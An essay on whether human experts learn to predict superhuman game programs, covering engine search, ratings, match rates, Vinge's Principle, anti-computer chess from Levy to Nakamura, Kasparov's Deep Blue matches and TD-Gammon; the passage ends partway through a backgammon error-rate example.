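# Do experts learn to predict superhuman systems through long exposure?

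## What it means to predict a stronger player

A system is superhuman at a task if it reliably beats the best humans on even terms. Computer programs are now superhuman at chess, Go, backgammon and poker. Professional players have spent years, in some games up to three decades, playing against these programs, studying their choices and using them to prepare for tournaments. After that much exposure, an expert might have an accurate picture of what the program will do next, or might only have rules of thumb that work in familiar situations. The difference also matters for supervising AI systems. People increasingly have to judge a system's outputs well enough to accept, correct or stop them, and some of those systems are better at the task than their supervisors. Games offer the longest record of people's experience with superhuman systems.

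### How an engine chooses a move

A game-playing program, or engine, combines search, which examines possible continuations, with evaluation, which scores the resulting positions numerically. The basic procedure is called minimax. As Stockfish's developers explain it, their engine, the most widely used in chess, goes through its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It then repeats the process one half-move deeper each time. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game and usually many more later, so with this plain version, even an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second would get only about eight or ten half-moves ahead.

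Stockfish searches much deeper because it skips nearly all possible lines of play. It prunes branches that look poor, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and searches important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves at each step. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found earlier. A person trying to reproduce Stockfish's choice by reasoning would therefore also have to reproduce its omissions.

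AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and the strongest Go programs use a different kind of search, guided by a neural network. One output of the network identifies promising moves, and another estimates the likely result. The search returns most often to the moves that keep looking good, and the engine usually plays the move it has visited most.

Evaluation has changed more than search. For decades programmers wrote it by hand, as a long list of terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure, which a player could read. On 6 August 2020 Stockfish gained a neural network that learns its evaluation from examples, at first alongside the hand-written one. Stockfish 16 removed the hand-written evaluation on 30 June 2023, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Since then nobody has been able to find out from the code why the engine prefers one quiet position to another.

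### What Elo ratings and centipawns measure

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. If one player is rated D points above the other, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.76 for a 200-point favourite and about 0.91 for a 400-point favourite.

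Ratings are only comparable within a pool of players who play each other. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gives Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, a classical rating of 2839 in September 2025, and *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives Stockfish 16 a rating of 3544 on an engine list. These ratings are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap in strength. One chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) earned a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans but 2299 against other programs. The Stockfish developers think it is almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale, because a human would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

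Engines report evaluations in pawns or centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +1.00 once meant an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. Learned evaluation made the number less closely related to material, and Stockfish's developers rescaled it so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. At 0.00, the two sides have equal winning chances and a draw is nearly certain. These percentages come from games Stockfish plays against itself, so they are a poor guide to how a game between two humans would go from the same position.

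### Five things an expert might predict

"Predicting the engine" can refer to any of five forecasts:

- the next move, meaning the exact move the engine will play in a given position
- the evaluation, meaning the number it will assign to that position
- the result of the game
- the general style, for example whether the engine tends to give up material for active pieces
- the failures, meaning the positions in which it will play badly.

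A class of positions in which an otherwise superhuman system plays badly is a blind spot.

A person can make one of these forecasts well and another badly. Somebody who learned the rules of chess yesterday can predict that Stockfish will beat the world champion, but little else about the game. A grandmaster may describe an engine's style well and still name the wrong move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15, which vary the engine's playing strength. Even when the engine's results matched those of humans at a given level, it did not choose the same moves they did.

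The last item on the list matters most for supervision, because a supervisor who can predict only a system's good decisions has no way of knowing when to step in.

### Vinge's Principle

A well-known argument holds that it is impossible to predict a stronger player's moves exactly. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a convincing story from the viewpoint of an intelligence far greater than his own. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

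1. Suppose a club player can name the move that Deep Blue would choose in any position.
2. The club player can then sit down at a board and play that move every time.
3. Those moves are Deep Blue's moves, so the club player will score at least as well as Deep Blue against any opponent.
4. But the club player was supposed to be weaker than Deep Blue. The supposition in step 1 must be false.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the same argument about superintelligence as a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

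Within a game the argument is sound, but it depends on the words "in any position", and nobody can predict moves in every position from memory. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, ran 100,000 games between two copies of Stockfish set to the level of an improving amateur, with some randomness in their choices. After White's tenth move the positions were about as varied as 99,895 equally likely ones, so almost every game had reached a different position. Human games repeat more because players memorize openings, but they too eventually reach unfamiliar positions.

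Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the system's actions, and he grants that statistical prediction can beat chance. An expert can know a great deal about how the system plays and still fail to predict many of its moves.

The four steps don't rule out predicting a stronger player's move correctly in 60% of positions, or in 90%. Ruoss and colleagues trained neural networks to predict Stockfish 16's judgments, then had the networks play without any search. A small network trained on a million games picked Stockfish's preferred move in 63% of test positions. The largest, trained on ten million games with 15.3 billion evaluated moves, reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament where the Stockfish setting that had supplied those evaluations reached 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would be expected to score less than a tenth of the points against that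 version of Stockfish, even after more exposure than any human will ever have.

A person can also assign probabilities to several moves. These forecasts should first be calibrated, meaning that the person's confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration isn't enough, because someone who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated even if they know nothing about the engine. The forecasts must also give higher probabilities to the moves the engine plays.

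Finding a move is harder than understanding it once it is on the board with the main variations beside it. A player who would never have thought of a queen sacrifice may need only a minute to confirm that it wins. But this ability has a limit. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of people in the eleventh century, who would have understood cooling a house with river water but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the facts that make it work. Even a grandmaster may lack the knowledge to understand some engine moves.

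Arbital limits the principle to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment on the entry that a person could in theory predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. That is true, but it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Anyone can do something similar today by running a second copy of the engine. The forecast will be excellent, but the knowledge is in the copy, not the person, and a supervisor who relies on it will miss whatever the original misses.

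The principle also does not apply in domains simple enough for humans to play perfectly. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, where no machine can do better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The argument does not weaken confidence about the result, which grows with the engine's strength. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a stronger agent's exact actions while being confident of their result.

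Uncertainty about a stronger player's moves differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose a club player faces Stockfish and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. A second opponent draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. The club player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the club player should expect to lose to Stockfish and beat the random opponent. A move forecast at 2% is probably a blunder if the random opponent plays it, but probably a strong move that the club player underestimated if Stockfish does.

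So the same surprise calls for opposite reactions, depending on who caused it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has criticised the minimax account of good play for leaving out this sort of judgment. In minimax, a position has a value that search uncovers. A player with limited time also has to consider what an odd-looking move implies about the opponent's calculations, how strong the opponent is, whether to complicate the game when behind or keep it solid when ahead, and which of the opponent's habits to exploit. Ngo proposes that a player evaluating a position should take into account that the opponent chose to enter it. A queen sacrifice that looks pointless is probably a trap if the opponent had many good alternatives, but it may be desperation if the opponent's position was already lost.

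A player who could search the whole game to the end would not need any of this, because they would learn nothing from the opponent's choices. No human or engine can do this, so the criticism still applies. Ngo acknowledges that writers on Vingean uncertainty have touched on some of these points, but thinks the technical language for them is missing.

The omission affects anyone who has to judge a superhuman system. Experts who see a strange move by Stockfish are usually right to assume that it is good for a reason they missed, but that assumption is wrong when the move comes from a blind spot. Yudkowsky also points out that a program can be unpredictable without being better, because it explores options that people find hard to handle. Experts can't tell these cases apart by surprise alone, so they need some idea of where the engine is reliable.

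### Match rate and its pitfalls

Much of the evidence on chess and Go players is a match rate, the share of positions in which a person's move is the same as the engine's first choice. Researchers can calculate it from ordinary game records, which go back long before engines were strong. But the players in those records were trying to win and had no reason to guess what an engine would do. Two good players will often choose the same move because it is good. A match rate can therefore rise because players improve, even if they know no more about the engine.

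Some positions offer almost no choice, such as when a player must recapture a piece. Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist and chess master who designed the statistical screening behind much cheating detection in chess. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025), he assumes for illustration that 20% of positions have a forced or otherwise obvious best move. On that assumption, a player who matches the engine in 60% of all positions gets 20 of those percentage points from obvious moves, and matches it in only half of the remaining positions.

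High agreement with an engine has misled people in public. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because his moves in one game matched those of Rybka, the best engine of the day, more than 80% of the time. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed the figure but showed that many of the matching moves were forced. Easy positions also raise the match rate. Hans Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves when he beat Carlsen in 2022, and Regan told The Spectrum, his university's student newspaper, that the model had projected 69% for that game. Regan's general rule, on the University at Buffalo's *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, is that agreement on a move far better than the alternatives means much less than agreement on one slightly better than many others.

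The opposite problem arises when several moves are equally good, because a player who picks any move but the engine's choice counts as wrong. David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, in the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*, avoid this by counting any move with the same evaluation as the engine's choice as a match. They also found that a game has no definitive match figure, because the figure varies with search depth and can differ between identical runs when the engine uses several processor threads.

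Engines do not often agree with each other either. Whittington and Schröder's *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum* describes a comparison of more than a hundred engines on over 8,000 positions, with each engine searching just one half-move ahead. Unrelated engines chose the same move about one time in three, according to rebel13.nl. An older test of 37 engines, *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, found an average agreement of 45.71%. These searches were shallow or very quick, and engines might agree more with longer ones. Still, a human match rate of 50% with one engine does not mean the human matched it half as often as a perfect player would.

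Memorised openings also inflate the figure. A professional may play 15 or 20 moves that an engine supplied during home preparation, and all of them will match. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro leave such moves out, and Regan's screening starts counting at move 9 by default.

### From single moves to whole games

Even an accurate match rate is a poor guide to how well a player predicts longer stretches of play. If a player names the engine's move half the time, and each success is independent, the chance of naming ten moves in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. At a match rate of 90%, the chance is still only about 35% for ten moves and 1.5% for a game of 40 moves.

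Correct predictions cluster because easy moves do. Suppose half of all ten-move stretches are easy, with a 90% chance of predicting each move, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The overall match rate is again 50%, but the chance of predicting a whole stretch is about 17%, compared with 1 in 1,024 if every move had a 50% chance. Almost all of those successes come from the easy stretches, since the chance of predicting a whole hard stretch is one in ten billion. Two people with the same match rate can therefore differ greatly in which stretches they can predict.

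A player who matches the engine on 38 moves out of 40 has a match rate of 95%, but the two missed moves may be the ones that decide the game. Keren's experiment gives an idea of how much those two moves can matter. White and Black were both copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, and a full-strength copy could choose White's move a limited number of times. Each score is an average over a million games.

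| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, well chosen | 0.705 |
| Two moves, well chosen | 0.822 |
| Up to five moves, chosen at random | 0.585 |

Two moves at the right moments helped White far more than five at random. The players were programs of modest strength. Stronger players leave fewer large mistakes to repair, so the exact figures will not carry over to grandmasters. The pattern probably will, because the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022) reports that a machine's advice on a move or two at a critical moment is enough for some high-level players to win. Keren's helper could also time its help by comparing its own move with the weaker one, but a human about to miss the decisive move usually has no such signal.

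Neural networks show the same gap between accuracy and strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) retrained a strong chess network in several ways and measured how well each version solved tactical puzzles and how strongly it played. The version trained only on puzzles improved the most on tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points, because it played worse in other positions.

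### Predictive model or local heuristic

An expert's knowledge of an engine can be a predictive model or a local heuristic. A predictive model stays accurate in positions, versions and circumstances the expert has not studied, while a local heuristic is a rule or memorised sequence that predicts the engine well only in situations like those already seen. Both can produce a high match rate in familiar situations, so distinguishing them requires testing the expert in unfamiliar ones.

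New positions are the easiest part of the test to arrange, but the expert must predict the engine's move before seeing it. The test should compare the expert with an equally strong player who has not studied the engine. If both predict equally well, the expert's success comes from general skill at the game.

New versions are a harder test because they change the engine an expert has learned to predict. A developers' note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) shows that the Stockfish evaluation corresponding to a 50% chance of winning rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 by July 2022. A player who had learned the first figure from experience was using an outdated rule two years later. The developers have since kept the scale constant, but the engine's evaluations of positions still change between versions. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, has a redesigned network trained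 on hundreds of billions of positions and gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. An expert who has a model of the engine should still be able to predict it after an update like that, or at least say what is likely to change.

The hardest test for an expert is to name the kind of position in which the engine will go wrong before an opponent or a researcher has demonstrated the failure. Many strong players can explain a blind spot once it has been demonstrated, and can then avoid or exploit it. This is useful, but it remains a local heuristic until it helps them find another blind spot.

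## Chess and checkers masters facing machines that caught up, 1978 to 2008

Strong players learned where chess programs go wrong long before those programs became superhuman, and for about thirty years they used this knowledge to win games. In this style, called anti-computer chess, the player steers toward positions that the program misjudges, even if they would be a poor choice against a human. The player has to predict the program's failures rather than its individual moves, so the results give some idea of how well experts knew the programs' weaknesses and how long that knowledge stayed correct.

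### Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master (one step below grandmaster), bet that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Until 1977 he saw no point in a formal match because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, in Toronto, and he described the match that autumn in The Spectator, a British magazine (Levy, 1978). In the first game he underestimated a sacrifice and got a terrible position, but the program failed to win an endgame with three extra pawns. In games 2 and 3 he played cautiously, attempting nothing, and waited for the program to damage its own position, which it did both times. He then needed only half a point to win the bet, so in game 4 he experimented with trying to out-calculate the program in forced sequences. He lost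 after overlooking several moves that the program had calculated. In game 5 he returned to his waiting strategy and won.

Five games is a small sample, but one player tried both approaches against the same program and lost only when he gave up the quiet one. Skill at playing computers was partly separate from playing strength. The Spectator (1989) warned that a stronger player with less experience of computers might be tempted to try tactics and get lost in the calculations.

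Later in 1989 Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, according to a University of Alberta account of a later checkers match. Levy hadn't competed seriously for more than ten years, the Chessprogramming wiki reports, and the program's developers had added 30 new terms to its evaluation before the match. We can't tell how much his lack of practice and the program's improvements each contributed to the defeat.

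### The faults players relied on

*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of chess between humans and computers, lists the weaknesses that grandmasters found when they began to study the programs' games closely around 1990. Most of these weaknesses follow from the programs' limited ability to look ahead and their heavy reliance on material when evaluating positions.

The limit on search causes the horizon effect. A program that searches eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) finds a loss within that range but misses one just beyond it. It can therefore evaluate a delayed loss as if it had been prevented. Suppose the program's bishop, worth about three pawns, is trapped, and the opponent will capture it on the eighth half-move. The program can give up a pawn with check, which forces a reply and delays the capture to the tenth half-move. The search no longer reaches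 the capture, so the program evaluates the position as one pawn down instead of three and gives up the pawn. On its next turn the capture is again eight half-moves away, and the program may give up another pawn, but it still loses the bishop in the end.

Programs also overvalued material. Müller and Schaeffer write that positional considerations rarely outweighed even a pawn in a program's evaluation, so programs would take a pawn even when that exposed their own king. Programs counted even trapped pieces at close to full value. For example, a program would count a black bishop on h8 as nearly a full bishop even if white pawns on f6, g5 and h4 shut it in and it might never move again.

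Closed positions, in which the pawns of both sides block each other, exposed these faults together. A good player spends many moves placing pieces behind the pawns before opening the position at the right moment. That moment was usually further ahead than the program could search, and the material stayed level in the meantime, so the program had little basis for choosing one move over another. It would often push a pawn or start an attack that weakened its own position, which is why Levy could win by waiting.

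A player who understood these faults could predict the programs' mistakes in positions they had never seen, which a memorised sequence would not allow. But the predictions held only while programs kept searching to a similar depth and valuing material in a similar way.

### Learning to beat programs at tournaments

David Bronstein, who had played a match for the world championship in 1951, learned to exploit the programs within a few years. In 1990 he lost in 24 moves to Hitech, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at the Aegon tournament, an annual event in The Hague where people played only against computers. At the 1992 and 1993 tournaments he scored 11½ points out of 12. He would give up a pawn, and the program would then play as if its position were better than it was while he attacked its king. In a 1993 game Hitech captured a pawn with a rook that could never get out again. Material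 looked level, but Bronstein knew that the rook was worth much less than the value the program gave it.

Bronstein agreed that dull, closed positions were the usual way to beat programs, but he preferred to make the game as complicated as possible. He and Levy succeeded by exploiting different faults in the machines, so neither needed to know fully how a program would play.

General rules about computers could also fail. At the 1995 Aegon tournament Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, lost to MChess Pro after following the common advice to simplify into an endgame and wait for the computer to make mistakes. John van der Wiel kept the position closed against another program there, Hiarcs, and won. In 1994 Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster with one of the best records against computers, chose an endgame that he expected the program WChess to misplay, but it defended well enough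 to draw.

Müller and Schaeffer also give the results of the Harvard Cup, where American grandmasters played programs with 25 minutes per side.

| Year | Grandmasters | Programs | Grandmasters' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 13½ | 2½ | 84% |
| 1991 | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 1992 | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| 1993 | 27 | 9 | 75% |
| 1994 | 29½ | 18½ | 61% |
| 1995 | 23½ | 12½ | 65% |

The grandmasters' share of the points fell over these years even as they gained experience with computers. The table probably understates how fast the machines improved, because the strongest ones played in 1989 but were replaced by ordinary microcomputer programs in 1991. At Aegon, where the human team was more mixed, the programs finished ahead for the first time in 1993 and won every year from 1995 to 1997.

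### Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician and checkers champion, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In December 1990 he played 14 exhibition games against Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's team developed at the University of Alberta.

In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) recalls playing Chinook's tenth move in the tenth game of the match. Tinsley looked up in surprise and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and evaluated its position as better. Several moves later its evaluation fell to equality, then to a disadvantage, and finally the team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by move 11 he had seen to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer estimates that Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost. The other 13 games of the match were draws,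 according to *Chinook* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996).

Tinsley made his forecast after seeing Chinook's move, and his surprise suggests he had expected a different one. He recognised a losing position that the program could not search far enough ahead to detect. That took extraordinary knowledge of checkers, which Schaeffer attributes to decades of intense study, but not necessarily much knowledge of Chinook. Tinsley was also still the stronger player, so the argument that nobody can predict a stronger player's every move did not apply to him.

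Around the time of their 1992 world championship match in London, Tinsley told Schaeffer that Chinook seemed weak in positions where one side was a piece behind. According to Schaeffer's match report, also titled *Man Versus Machine*, this had been true. In the weeks before the match, Chinook lost to two other players because it misjudged such positions, and the team corrected the error. In game 14 Tinsley ended up a piece behind and lost. Several experienced masters in the audience also misjudged the position and rushed up to congratulate him on a beautiful draw.

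Chinook's team kept changing the program during the match against Tinsley. They added knowledge about vulnerable pieces before game 13, adjusted the search before game 29, and on the last day made it less likely to exchange pieces. Schaeffer calls the Chinook of the last 12 games a different program from the one that played the first 28. Tinsley still won the match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, though one win was a forfeit after the program stopped responding.

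Building a similar machine may have taught people more about Chinook than playing against it. Martin Bryant, who wrote the rival program Colossus, told Schaeffer in a 1996 personal message that he probably knew Chinook's weaknesses better than anyone, including Tinsley and Schaeffer. Schaeffer quotes the message in *One Jump Ahead*, but no match between Bryant and Chinook tested the claim.

### Kasparov's preparation for Deep Blue

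Schaeffer had told Tinsley about Chinook's new computer and its database of solved endgames. Garry Kasparov knew much less about Deep Blue when he played it again in New York in May 1997.

In his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, Kasparov lost the opening game, identified weaknesses in the machine's play, and then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. Over the next year, IBM's team doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired Joel Benjamin to improve its chess knowledge. Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's games. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview with Doggers, he says the contract promised only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had not played any. His expectations therefore rested mostly on the 1996 version and on other programs.

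In the first game of the rematch, the machine played exactly as Kasparov had expected, Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, their 1997 account of the match. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn to reach the kind of position in which programs overvalued their material, and his pawns decided the game. But the game ended with a move that made no sense.

### The rook move at the end of game 1

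Deep Blue, playing Black, was losing when it moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move (44...Rd1), and it resigned one move later. Murray Campbell, one of its developers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the machine had been calculating a move to prolong the game as long as possible, but switched at the last second to a random one because of a bug. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

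Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, gives a similar account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. According to a passage BB+ quoted in the chess forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the machine had intended to play 44...Rf5. The same bug had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue lose a pawn in a training match.

No amount of experience with chess programs would have let Kasparov predict this move. His team wrongly assumed that it had come from the machine's calculations. It is uncertain whether this affected his play in the next game. Kasparov told Doggers that the second game was the one that haunted him.

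### Two quiet moves in game 2

Kasparov chose a passive opening in game 2. The Independent's *Chess* column called this a misguided attempt to reach a blocked position that the machine would not understand. Deep Blue handled the position very well and slowly restricted Kasparov's pieces.

On move 36, Deep Blue could have attacked Kasparov's pawns by moving its queen to b6. Kasparov expected a computer to take material when it could. Instead, the machine exchanged pawns with 36.axb5, which opened a file for its rooks, and then played 37.Be4. The bishop blocked Kasparov's e-pawn, whose advance had been his main hope of counterplay. Kasparov thought that only the world's top players could find 37.Be4, and he even suggested that a human had intervened.

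Schaeffer and Plaat explain the bishop move as a result of Deep Blue's search, with no human help. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move, compared with its usual three. It first ranked the queen move higher, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get compensation for the lost material. The bishop move kept White's advantage without allowing this. A program that gave heavy weight to material could therefore still choose a quiet move if it searched far enough ahead.

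Kasparov did not accept this explanation. He told Doggers that, as he remembered it, Deep Blue had evaluated 37.Be4 at +51 centipawns, when it could instead have won pawns worth about 300. He wanted IBM to show him the calculation that valued his counterplay at the other 250, and says it never did. But Deep Blue only had to calculate far enough to find a line in which the pawns were worth less than they seemed, without judging them dangerous as a human would.

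Kasparov resigned this game after Deep Blue's 45th move. Analysts soon found that he could probably have forced a draw with 45...Qe3, by repeatedly checking the white king. Kasparov told Doggers that he would have played this move against a human, but assumed that a machine could not have missed the draw. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the draw was just beyond the range of Deep Blue's search. Doggers mentions that Hsu, in his book, attributes the miss to a bug instead.

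Within eight moves, Kasparov had gone from underestimating Deep Blue to overestimating it. He argued that a program able to find 37.Be4 should also have seen the draw. Finding the move and seeing the draw may well require similar skill from a human player, but according to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue could calculate the consequences of 37.Be4 and not those of the line that led to the draw.

### The knight sacrifice in game 6

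The match was level before the last game. Kasparov, playing Black, chose the Caro-Kann, an opening he rarely played against people. On move 7 he attacked a white knight with a pawn (7...h6). Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn (8.Nxe6) and got an overwhelming attack. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move.

The sacrifice was already known. The Spectator (1997) pointed out that a standard openings book Kasparov co-wrote in 1989 condemned 7...h6. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves, since Black normally plays 7...Bd6 before ...h6.

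Kasparov has since described it as deliberate. In a video reported in ChessBase's *What is Garry up to* (2018), he says he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected the computer to retreat its knight to e4. He says machines did not sacrifice a piece for a pawn unless they could calculate a concrete result, and he believed the sacrifice was not in the database of openings that grandmasters had prepared for Deep Blue.

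Other programs had contributed to this expectation. Kasparov told Doggers that he had seen a program retreat the knight in this position, apparently on the advice of Frederic Friedel, a member of his team, but he no longer remembered which program. Doggers also quotes Malcolm Pein, a chess master who bought the team the commercial program ChessGenius during the match. Pein says the team was convinced that Deep Blue took its openings from ChessGenius, although he told them he was certain it did not.

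Deep Blue's knight sacrifice came from its opening book, but members of its team gave different accounts of when they added it. Miguel Illescas, one of the team's grandmasters, said in an interview that they had looked at the position on the morning of the game. Hsu and Benjamin say the move had been in the book for weeks, and Illescas later deferred to Benjamin's account. Either way, Deep Blue did not have to calculate whether to sacrifice the knight, so the game did not test whether Kasparov was right about what its search would choose.

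His explanation also calls for some caution, because he gave it two decades later and told Doggers that he still does not understand why he played the move. He was exhausted after the fifth game, in which Deep Blue's unexpected 11...h5 had already confused him.

### Kramnik and Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had better conditions for his 2002 match against Deep Fritz because he could study the program beforehand. In a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik says he first went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop. Fritz chose the same moves as Deep Blue nine times out of ten in positions that required deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move in positional decisions.

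This comparison helps explain Kasparov's difficulties. Another program could be a good guide to Deep Blue's tactics but a much worse guide to the quiet moves that surprised him in game 2. Kramnik used a later program and gives only a rough estimate, so the figure is not an exact match rate.

Kramnik began his match against Deep Fritz with two wins and two draws. He lost the fifth game after blundering a piece, and the sixth after sacrificing material for an attack, which suited the program's strength in calculation. The match ended in a 4–4 draw. The two losses do not show that he had misunderstood the program, because a player can know which positions to avoid and still blunder, or be tempted into them as Levy was in 1978.

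Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz in 2006, overlooking a checkmate in one move in one game. He thinks beating a top program was still possible then, though difficult, and had become impossible by around 2010.

### Nakamura, Rybka and the end of the old weaknesses

In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura showed that a human could still beat one of the best chess engines by keeping the position blocked. He beat Rybka in 271 moves in an online game with three minutes per side. Nakamura gave up material to keep the position closed, then moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka evaluated its own position as better because it had more material. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka eventually opened the position to avoid this. That let Nakamura's pieces in, and he won.

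Rybka had little time to search in this fast game, and a single game can't show how often the same plan would have failed. But thirty years after Levy's match, a top program still had a related weakness. The idea that computers misjudge blocked positions had lasted much longer than most knowledge of particular machines. Tinsley's opinion of Chinook became outdated when its team corrected an error, and Kasparov's experience with the 1996 Deep Blue misled him about the 1997 version. Each expert had learned the faults of particular versions, which the developers were also studying.

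Later engines lost most of these weaknesses. Faster computers and more selective search let them look much further ahead, so they could calculate many long plans that had once been out of reach. Programmers also addressed blocked positions directly. Stockfish, for example, reduces its evaluation as the fifty-move limit approaches, so an advantage it cannot use gradually counts for less. The neural networks introduced in 2020 could also give little value to an extra rook with no open lines. Engines still misjudge some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, but this usually helps a human to draw rather than to win.

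## What backgammon, poker and Dota 2 players learned about their machines, 1992 to 2026

Chess masters mostly studied programs to find out where they went wrong. Backgammon players began copying a program's moves in the early 1990s, when it was still slightly weaker than the best humans, and their choices may since have come to match a machine's more closely than those of players of any other game. Poker professionals and players of Dota 2, a team video game, had less favourable conditions for learning, because the poker program changed overnight during the professionals' match and the Dota 2 program was open to the public for only four days.

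### TD-Gammon and the opening plays it changed

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board of 24 numbered spaces. A player can hit an opponent's checker that stands alone and send it back to the far end. A normal win scores one point. A win before the opponent has taken any checkers off the board scores two and is called a gammon. Either player can offer to double the stakes.

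Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and described the method in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). After each move, the training algorithm shifted the network's estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one, or toward the actual result if the game had ended. To choose a play, the program scored every position it could legally reach and picked the best.

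In 1991 the first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three strong humans, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon soon changed how experts opened the game. For 30 years, almost all experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from space 6 to space 5. This "slot" risked a hit for a chance to build a strong blocking position. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated the slot below the "split", which separates the two checkers furthest back by moving one from space 24 to space 23. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. By 1995, Tesauro writes, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments. Later analysis has brought it back as an option for 2-1, where the two plays are nearly equal.

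Robertie's analysis relied on rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Tesauro gives an example from the final of a 1988 tournament, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. Three world-class commentators approved of Sylvester's play. TD-Gammon instead chose a play that used half of the roll to advance two checkers from space 21 to space 17, which experts would traditionally have rejected. In a rollout, this play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. From this example, experts concluded that space 17 was generally a better defensive foothold than they had thought.

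Backgammon experts also knew where TD-Gammon was weak. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's most respected analysts, thought its judgment was far better than his own in complex positions but found faults in its play in technical ones, where a human could calculate the right move. Robertie reported small errors in endgames and doubling decisions. Tesauro expected a search one step deeper to remove many of the endgame errors, so experts also had an explanation for them.

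### What a backgammon error rate measures

Players could also use rollouts to grade their own play precisely. A position's equity is the average number of points a player can expect to win from it. Suppose White has a 40% chance of a normal win, a 15% chance of winning a gammon, a 35% chance of a normal loss and a 10% chance of losing a gammon. White's equity is then 0.40 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.35 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.15 points. If White could have reached this position but chose one with an equity of 0.12, the error reduced White's equity by 0.03 points.

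A player's error rate is the total equity lost divided by the number of decisions. Take two players who each make 20 decisions:

| | Plays matching the program | Cost of the other plays | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 of 20 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.16 / 20 = 0.008 |
| Ben | 14 of 20 | 0.005 each for six plays | 0.03 / 20 = 0.0015 |

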